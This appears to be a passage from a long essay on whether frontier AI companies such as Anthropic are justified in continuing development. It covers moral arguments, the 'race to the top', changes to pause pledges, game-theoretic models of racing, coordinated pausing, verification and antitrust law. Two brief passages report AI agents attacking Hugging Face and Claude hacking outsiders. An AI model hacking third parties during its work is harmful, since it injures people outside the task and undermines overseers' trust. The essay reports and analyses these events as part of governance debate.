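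Williams had already considered the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replied that Jim's horror at shooting a captive expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against nineteen lives. Calling him squeamish does not show that the belief is false. Glover thought this gave feelings too much authority. Experiments on animals may disgust someone who decides, on reflection, that the medical benefits justify them. An atheist with a strict religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning. Neither loses their integrity by overruling the feeling. Glover also objected that the Solzhenitsyn principle relies on a large moral difference between doing harm and knowingly allowing it, and he doubted that there is such a difference.

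Williams returned to this worry in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, where he argued that much depends on what the person is thinking about. George is thinking about other people if he refuses because of what the weapons would do to them, but about himself if he refuses in order to remain a man of integrity. Glover had already drawn a similar distinction with a joke at Williams's expense. If Jim says he simply can't bring himself to shoot, we can admire his character and still think he chose badly. But he might instead say that he once read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people will die. He would then be putting himself first, like the old woman with the onion.

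Williams remarked that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives, whose lives are at risk, quite properly have no interest in Jim's. Most people likewise have no interest in whether the directors of an AI company feel innocent. They want the directors to do whatever makes the public safest, so an appeal to integrity will not persuade them if that means staying and is unnecessary if it means leaving.

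In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the man may know where his group has hidden bombs that will soon go off. Walzer thought that giving the order could be right and that the politician would still be guilty of a wrong, which a good politician would recognise and feel. On this view, a careful developer could be right to stay at the frontier and still owe something to the people it endangers, such as candour about the risk and acceptance of rules it would rather avoid. The comparison is generous to the developer, though, because Walzer's politician holds public office and expects the bombs to explode within hours, while a company chooses itself for the task, earns money from it and has years to look for a better option.

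MacAskill's defence of other controversial jobs raises a different difficulty. If taking part in harm were always wrong, much ordinary employment would be wrong, since most large organisations do some harm. People who think nobody should build frontier AI therefore have to show that building it is more like making chemical weapons than refining oil.

### How much risk is wrong

Unlike a weapon, which is meant to hurt people, an AI company's product is useful but may kill people by accident. A principle against building it therefore needs a threshold for how much risk is too much. It can't forbid all risk, because drivers, power stations and drug companies all put strangers in some danger, and banning that would bring most of life to a halt.

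A threshold is more plausible, but a threshold for each company would not work. Suppose no company may run more than a 1% risk of killing everyone, and five companies each run an independent risk of 0.9%. All five comply, but the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4.4%. Each company would be reasoning like Glover's bandits, so the limit has to apply to the whole industry. Any number will be somewhat arbitrary, and nobody can measure the risk precisely. This matters less if the danger is as great as some researchers fear, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more does not need to know exactly where the limit lies.

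Consent makes a large difference to whether imposing a risk is wrong. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one-in-five chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees to it, but operating without that agreement is a serious wrong, even if the odds favour the operation. Nobody has asked the public to agree to a risk of extinction. Customers who pay for a chatbot have not agreed to it, and people who have never used one face the same danger. An elected legislature could perhaps accept some risk for its citizens, but it has no authority to do so for the rest of the world.

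Expected benefits also matter, especially when they go to the people who bear the risk. AI may cure diseases that would otherwise kill many of the people it endangers. A dying patient has good reason to try a dangerous cure, but a healthy person has much less and might prefer to wait until the treatment is safer. Developers also claim that their work reduces a danger others have already created. If so, a strict ban on imposing risk seems mistaken, because it would also stop a doctor from giving an unconscious patient a hazardous drug that improves his overall chance of survival.

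### The argument over Anthropic

These disagreements came together in an online argument about Anthropic in 2025. One side drew a "hard line" against developing technology that was likely to kill them and their friends, and said they would ask a company to stop even if the company believed its rivals would do the killing less carefully. The other side thought the comparison with murder failed because a murderer's victim lives if the murderer stops, whereas if Anthropic stops, another company may build the same technology and everyone may die anyway.

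Anthropic's critic answered that other people's plans to murder Bob don't entitle anyone to murder him, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. 80,000 Hours made a similar argument with its hitman example. The critic's opponent instead compared Anthropic to a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness, and the critic replied that surgeons need consent.

Neither comparison fits very well. The extra murderer wants Bob dead, whereas Anthropic wants people to live and thinks that a careful company at the frontier can make this more likely. Anthropic is more like someone who joins the gang to thwart it. Many people would forgive him if it worked, but they would want to know why he was so sure that it would. No company has the kind of evidence a surgeon has from earlier patients who survived the operation, because none has yet kept a superhuman AI under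 control.

The critic argued that people are bad at predicting the effects of what they do, so they get better results by keeping to simple rules such as "don't build a doomsday machine". The opponent replied that this did not settle the disagreement, because they would still have to argue about which rule has the best results. Ordinary moral rules also developed when doing nothing was usually safe, but one company's inaction does not make anyone safe when several are racing. The opponent favoured mutual nuclear disarmament, for example, but did not think that one country should give up its weapons alone.

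The opponent is right that a rule needs a defence when following it might leave people worse off. But the critic's worry about human judgment is especially serious here, because most of the people who decide whether Anthropic makes the race safer will become rich if they decide that it does. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from them than from someone with nothing to gain, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

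The critic also challenged the assumption that someone will inevitably build the technology. A developer that accepts this assumption is like a general who calls war inevitable, asks only how to keep it short, and so will never hold himself responsible for starting one. Each company that cites the others as its reason for continuing helps create the situation it uses as an excuse. If the major countries banned large training runs, nobody would need to choose between building dangerous AI and leaving it to someone worse.

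A researcher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 conceded much of this. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI did not justify the risk of anyone developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the present understanding of how to make it safe. He thought the only viable justification was that somebody else might develop it anyway, though he did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own. If he is right about the justification, a company can't defend its work by citing benefits such as cures for diseases. It has to show that its rivals would go ahead without it and that its presence makes people safer.

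## The case for staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold back the ones that look dangerous, and how well governments supervise developers. On this view, the risk is not fixed, and developers have more choices than whether to build AI. A company that builds it carefully could therefore reduce the risk for everyone.

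In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls this a "middle way". He thinks that building too fast is reckless, but that declining to build either deprives people of AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

These considerations count more against a worldwide halt than against one company's exit, because other American companies would still be ahead of China if one left. The case for staying therefore depends on Anthropic's effect on safety.

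### Why Anthropic began building large models

Anthropic originally gave a narrower reason for building frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company existed largely because safety research needs such models. The most serious dangers might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

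Anthropic admitted that research meant to make AI safe could also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and at first it tried to avoid this. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept private most of its research on making models more capable. On this reasoning, a developer has to be near the frontier but does not have to lead.

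*Core views* also described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and warn others. If the situation were nearly that bad, the company might turn to safety research and to halting AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic said it would assume that things might be this bad until it had enough evidence that they weren't.

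These scenarios describe how hard it is to make AI safe, but a developer about to train a model needs to know how likely its precautions are to fail. Safe AI may be possible in principle even if the next model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2025 that the intermediate scenario was the most likely, and put the chance of extinction or an extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10%. He took this as a reason to do safety research but didn't say how high the risk would have to be to justify stopping development.

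Amodei's promise to stop has the same gap, because a company could still believe that safe AI is possible while taking a risk that most people would consider outrageous. But he said in July 2025 that he would call for a slowdown if models became much more powerful and safety techniques did not improve. In September 2026 he called for one, having concluded that the techniques were not keeping up.

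### How the race to the top works

In a note titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that *Core views* did not explain why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer is the race to the top, in which a successful company gets its rivals to copy its responsible practices.

Suppose Anthropic finds a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, so rivals can use it without inventing it themselves. A researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of this work. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. The rivals also hear from some customers who want the same safeguard and from journalists who ask why they don't have it. They then adopt it for commercial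 reasons, whether or not their directors care about safety.

Amodei compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because nobody directs it. He distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The effect is probably strongest for safeguards that are cheap or improve the product. A company has an obvious reason to copy a method that stops its models from misleading customers, but much less reason to copy a decision to delay a profitable model.

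Even a little influence could be enough to justify staying. In the earlier example of five equally productive companies, one closure cut the industry's output by 2%. Suppose the five are also equally dangerous. If losing the closed company's influence made the remaining work just over 2% more dangerous per unit, total risk would be higher than before the closure. Someone who doubts that Anthropic has transformed the industry could still easily believe it has made that much difference.

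One recent case fits Amodei's account. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company follows its safety practices. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. By late November OpenAI had evaluators too, although Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called them only "somewhat embedded" (*AI #195*).

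But OpenAI had other reasons to accept them. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and the government was paying attention. Similarly, rivals' safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach's *Two Anthropics* notes that this may be because all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure.

On recruitment, outsiders have only Amodei's word that the conversations change what rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that candidates may praise whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. Interviewing people who turned down other companies would be a simple way to check.

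### What a developer would give up

The most direct loss would be research on the strongest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn so little from the models they had then about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This supports his claim that safety researchers need powerful models, but it also suggests that a developer that stopped now would have plenty to study for some time. Its research would suffer later, when newer models behaved in ways the old ones did not. Embedded evaluators show that people who don't work for a developer can study its latest models, though they need its permission unless the law requires access.

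A developer that left the frontier would also lose the influence on legislation that comes from being subject to it. Politicians can dismiss an outside critic who says a safety rule is affordable more easily than a company that will have to obey it. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for a federal law, including testing and auditing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A former developer could still give evidence, perhaps more freely, but the rules it asked for would no longer bind it.

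A developer that stays at the frontier can also show that careful practices are compatible with making money. When a rival says that a safeguard would ruin it, the best reply is to point to a profitable company that already uses it. Anthropic's models, for example, refuse an unusually wide range of biological questions because the company fears that someone will use its models to make a weapon. A company that had shut down could still publish its methods, but rivals might conclude from its closure that the methods were bad for business.

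Anthropic would lose its staff as well, many of whom joined because of its attitude to safety. The world would lose less than Anthropic, since these people would find other work. Some might do more good at a government institute, or at a rival with fewer people like them. Others might not get the computing power or the freedom to continue their work anywhere else.

Finally, if Anthropic left the frontier, OpenAI would take the lead almost at once, and it might be a less careful leader. In late November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. A leader can also slow down without immediately falling behind, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would use a lead this way.

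### Supporting restraint from inside

Some people at Anthropic defend working there while holding views that sound like reasons to leave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. He is the researcher who conceded much of the critic's case in the online argument over Anthropic. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more and thought that no developer had an adequate plan. He also wanted a global agreement not to build superintelligence until researchers understood it far better.

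Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought a frontier company could do some things better than outsiders could. It can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish the results, support regulation and pauses, and warn officials with the authority of first-hand knowledge. He thought the industry would probably be worse without Anthropic. But he saw that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else if the company didn't exist, and it may have hired too much of the field's safety talent.

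He also thought working at a harmful company could be right if the employee's own work did enough good, though this defends the employee and not the company.

Carlsmith's support for Anthropic had limits. He was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing when this would seriously damage its business. He thought it might one day have to drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public safety research, and wished he were more confident that it would. He planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, though he acknowledged that he could lose a lot of money if it dropped out.

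Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, has described when he would stop building if he ran an AI company. Speaking only for himself, he said he would not decide on a capability level in advance. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do safety research instead. The decision is harder when nobody is sure whether a model could take over or would want to. He would then consider what a pause could accomplish. Governments might take the announcement seriously and other companies might stop, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

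Karnofsky and Dickens both think the value of stopping depends heavily on how other people react, and they differ mainly in what reaction they expect. Karnofsky's approach makes it easy for a company to put off stopping, because the company can always say that the world isn't ready to listen. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders would struggle to show that it should already have stopped.

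### Two races at once

Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more power to pull its rivals towards better practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz describes this as two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and says that Anthropic induces other companies to run in both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

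The disagreement is largely about what it takes to make AI safe. If thorough testing, close monitoring and moderate care are enough, then spreading good practices quickly may be worth some acceleration. If safety depends on a scientific advance that nobody has made, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still fail, and acceleration would leave less time to make the advance. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take the first view, since nothing else would justify the strategy.

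Even a small acceleration can undermine the case for staying. In the five-company example, if the company's presence makes its rivals' work 2% safer but also leads them to do about 2% more of it, staying achieves nothing. Both effects are hard to measure.

The industry's history gives the critics some support. Shane Legg was writing about superintelligence and its dangers before he co-founded DeepMind, which now belongs to Google. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make sure AI benefited humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company. Each new company added competition. According to Anthropic, some of its founding team had led the training of GPT-3, which it calls arguably the first modern large language model. Others might have done all this a little later, but that seems less likely in the early years, when few people had both the money and the conviction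 to train such large models.

Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So a developer could stay just behind the frontier, where it would have strong models to study and some influence over its rivals without setting the pace. Some people thought Anthropic had promised to do this. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who published a long criticism of the company in late 2025, wrote that two early investors left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was only ever a strategy. The talks were private, so outsiders can't settle what Amodei promised, but the strategy has changed. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common tests.

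The company now seems to consider leading very important. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark appears in a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This view of leading conflicts with both what Amodei says about the race to the top and the reasoning in *Core views*.

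### Influence when it is costly

A company's place at the frontier does the public little good if the company won't risk that place to make people safer. Samin's best evidence that Anthropic might not take that risk is how its Responsible Scaling Policy has changed. In October 2023 the company said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, but it later removed this commitment without announcing the change. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also relaxed the protection it required against employees stealing the model. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, which fits the same pattern.

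Anyone can compare the versions and see these changes, but the reasons for them are harder to know. A company that is learning from experience may have good reasons to rewrite its rules, but Samin argues that honest learning would sometimes make the rules more demanding, whereas Anthropic's changes keep making its position easier. Readers can't check some of his claims about Anthropic's private lobbying because they rely on unnamed sources. He also thinks other frontier developers have behaved worse, which matters if one of them would take Anthropic's place.

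Calvin's list, which covers the year to October 2026, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the abandoned pause pledge and a new compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. He also objected to Anthropic's letter telling Congress that misconfiguration, not a model's goals, best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that Anthropic needed flexible policies, but accepted that it could have handled the letter better. He listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's complaints. It had supported SB 53, restricted biological questions, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but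 thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

Outsiders can confirm much of what is on both lists by reading the laws and policies and testing whether Claude answers dangerous questions about biology. But they have to rely on Anthropic's account of how much revenue it gave up and what it would have done if safety had been its only concern. Some of these choices may also have been good business. A company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon could expect ruinous lawsuits and regulation, so even a purely selfish developer might have strict safeguards.

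Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, which would have let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any disaster happened. Anthropic asked legislators to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. By Samin's count, legislators granted most of its requests in full or in part, but Anthropic still did not formally support the bill. Its influence may have made the bill easier to pass, but it also weakened it.

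A similar dispute arose in October 2026 over a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The following month Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its new investors may prefer the weaker version. If its lobbyists press for the stronger version anyway, that will be better evidence for staying at the frontier than Amodei's essays are.

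## The case for stopping only if others stop

Many people who think Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone would be glad to see it stop with its rivals. Conditional restraint is a commitment to slow or stop if specified others verifiably do so too, and it avoids most of the objections to abstention. If all the leading developers stop at once, no rival is left to take over the work, a less careful company doesn't take the lead, and no company loses influence to a competitor. The benefits of AI still arrive later, but someone who thinks the risk is high may well accept the delay.

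How much a joint halt achieves depends on which developers join it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So a pact among American companies alone might delay frontier development by about half a year.

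### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace themselves by slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers below represent how good each company considers the outcome, counting both its profits and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
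| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, a situation in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but not otherwise. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will pace. Then A can expect

pacing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

A company does better by pacing when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other company pacing. This holds when *p* is above 2/3. If each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pace, both will race, even though both would rather pace together.

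Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the world economy.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's expected payoff from racing is now 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* it can expect from pacing, however likely B is to pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios compared the industry to. Both companies race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both paced.

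A unilateral stop has different effects in the two games. If B closes for good, A can be certain that B won't race. In the assurance game, A then gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it paces. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing, so it races and gets its best outcome. It would do so however much it trusted B. To change A's choice, B would have to change what A wants, for example by convincing A's directors that the winner of the race would probably die along with everyone else, or by prompting a law that made racing unprofitable. Dickens's hope that a shutdown would make rivals take the danger seriously therefore matters more than his hope that it would show them coordination is possible.

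One exit usually does less when there are several rivals. Suppose there are five companies. For each, pacing is worth 4 if all the others pace and 0 if any of them races, while racing is worth 3 if all the others pace and 2 otherwise. A company will then pace only if it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that all its rivals will. If it gives each of its four rivals an independent 90% chance of pacing, the chance that all four pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so it races. If one rival closes, the chance that the other three pace is 0.9³, or about 73%, so it paces. But if it gives each rival only an 80% chance, the closure raises the chance that all the remaining rivals pace from 41% to 51%, which is still too low. A closure can lead the others to pace if they already almost trust one another and no new company replaces the one that closed.

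Companies that say they would slow down if the others did are claiming to be in an assurance game. Some of them may mean it but wrongly believe that their rivals would slow down too. The game could also change, since the gain from racing alone grows as companies get closer to AI that can do their research for them.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI made the oldest of these commitments in its 2018 Charter, which sets out its principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

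Under this clause, OpenAI would have stopped because a rival was winning and deserved trust, and the rival would have carried on. Stopping could have ended a race between the two companies without slowing the technology much. Outsiders could hardly have checked whether the condition was met, because it depended on a forecast and on OpenAI's opinion of a competitor's values. Anthropic now has the leading public model and describes itself as safety-conscious, but the Charter names nobody to decide whether it qualifies.

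OpenAI nevertheless relied on the clause for its reputation. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they don't mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he doesn't say what would trigger them.

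Anthropic's original pause pledge was much more specific. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company said its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. The pause depended on the state of Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of what its rivals were doing. Anyone with access to the company's test results could in principle have checked whether a pause was required.

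The pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, pointed out that it had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter on the piece looked back at an earlier explanation of such commitments, which described delaying development "if needed" until safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd if this had meant delaying only if other companies did too.

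Competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge in February 2026. GovAI reports a second justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise to stop alone has this drawback, because the company that reports the danger is also the one that would have to stop.

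In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
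- If there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

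None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. With leads of a few months, that is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, and the one where the 2023 pledge would have hurt it most. One reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

Outsiders can partly test these conditions by comparing published models and safety reports and by checking whether Anthropic has delayed a release. But they can't see what its rivals are training in private, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as clear evidence or a significant lead. In February, the company tied "highly capable" to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, sets the threshold at either a model that could replace all of the company's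 research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. Anthropic conceded there that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay from its research institute about AI that designs its own successors. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They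 would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

These are sensible conditions, and an inspector could check whether the parties had met most of them. But Anthropic didn't specify the trigger, and "expect" is a prediction about its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the offer as "only a vague willingness to participate". It also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the essay appeared and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. The releases show that Anthropic could make the offer without holding back new models, but they don't show that the offer was insincere, since nobody had met its conditions.

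In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories did not promise to do anything themselves, and the letter sets no condition under which anyone should slow down.

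That vagueness probably explains the support. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". But one signatory from OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development. Nate Soares complained that the letter still understated the danger, and said that if experts disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defended the wording as about the strongest that so many people would sign. He also reproduced a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's, 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind,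 and hardly any of xAI's.

### Designs for stopping together

A joint pause needs a trigger that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or helping to design biological weapons. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model.
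2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and stop publishing related research, so that others could not easily copy the capability. They could not recall a model once people had downloaded its parameters, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not make the parameters of frontier models available for download, though several of the strongest Chinese developers do.

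Coordinated pausing gives a developer less reason to hide a dangerous result than a promise to stop alone does. Under Anthropic's old policy, a company that reported such a result would have paused while its rivals gained on it, whereas under coordinated pausing the rivals pause too. Some incentive to hide a failure remains, because a rival whose model is different enough may carry on, and the developer still loses sales. Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest details open, including what score counts as failing and how similar a rival's model must be before the rival has to pause. They think the bar for failing should be high, since a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes.

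They describe four ways to organise this. Each company could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. All of them could sign an agreement to pause, or all could hire the same auditor, who would test every company's models and tell the others if one failed. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. A company can abandon a voluntary scheme as soon as it becomes expensive, so only the legal version would bind a developer that never wanted to join.

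Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers, rather than companies, would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months. The pledge would take effect only once enough of their peers at the leading developers had also made it. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. The proposal includes a preliminary survey of what terms researchers would accept, so neither the number of pledges required nor the length of the stoppage is settled.

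This addresses the fear of acting alone, since nobody has to leave until many others do. The public would also learn something from the running total even if it never reached the target, and pledging to risk one's job shows more commitment than signing a letter. But the practical problems are serious. Organisers would have to confirm where people worked without exposing them to their employers. Researchers on some American work visas would have about 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. Once the target was reached, some people would back out, and others might back out because they expected this. One reader also estimated that less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's halt would need people from companies such as xAI, where almost nobody had signed even the milder letter.

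### Checking that the others have stopped

Verification matters most if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each of them would like to race in secret while the other paces. Suppose that B cheats on an agreement and A, on discovering this, goes back to racing. If B gets away with it for a fraction *d* of the period, its average payoff is

5*d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 + 3*d*.

Honest pacing would have brought it 4, so cheating leaves it worse off if A finds out before two thirds of the period has passed. This assumes that the gains from cheating build up evenly. If a few secret months were enough to build AI that could improve itself, A would have to discover the cheating almost immediately.

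Computing power is the easiest thing to monitor. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required. Training runs above 10²² would need official approval and monitoring. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could track new chips and use intelligence agencies, power consumption and whistleblowers to find existing ones. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

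Fudan University's analysts are more pessimistic. They argue that companies can train models covertly in private data centres, that better algorithms are hard to detect from outside, and that much AI work is moving onto classified military networks. They also think development is too decentralised for any pause to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues are more convincing on large training runs, since a start-up without thousands of chips can't secretly train a frontier model. Algorithms are a much bigger problem. As they improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so the draft agreement also has to ban some research. Research ideas are far easier to hide than data centres.

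A short pause among a few American companies would need much less elaborate verification. Evaluators with employee-like access, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to accept, could probably tell whether a large training run had stopped. They could not check a company that refused to let them in.

### Antitrust law

US law might forbid companies to agree to pause, even if they trusted one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause closely resembles one.

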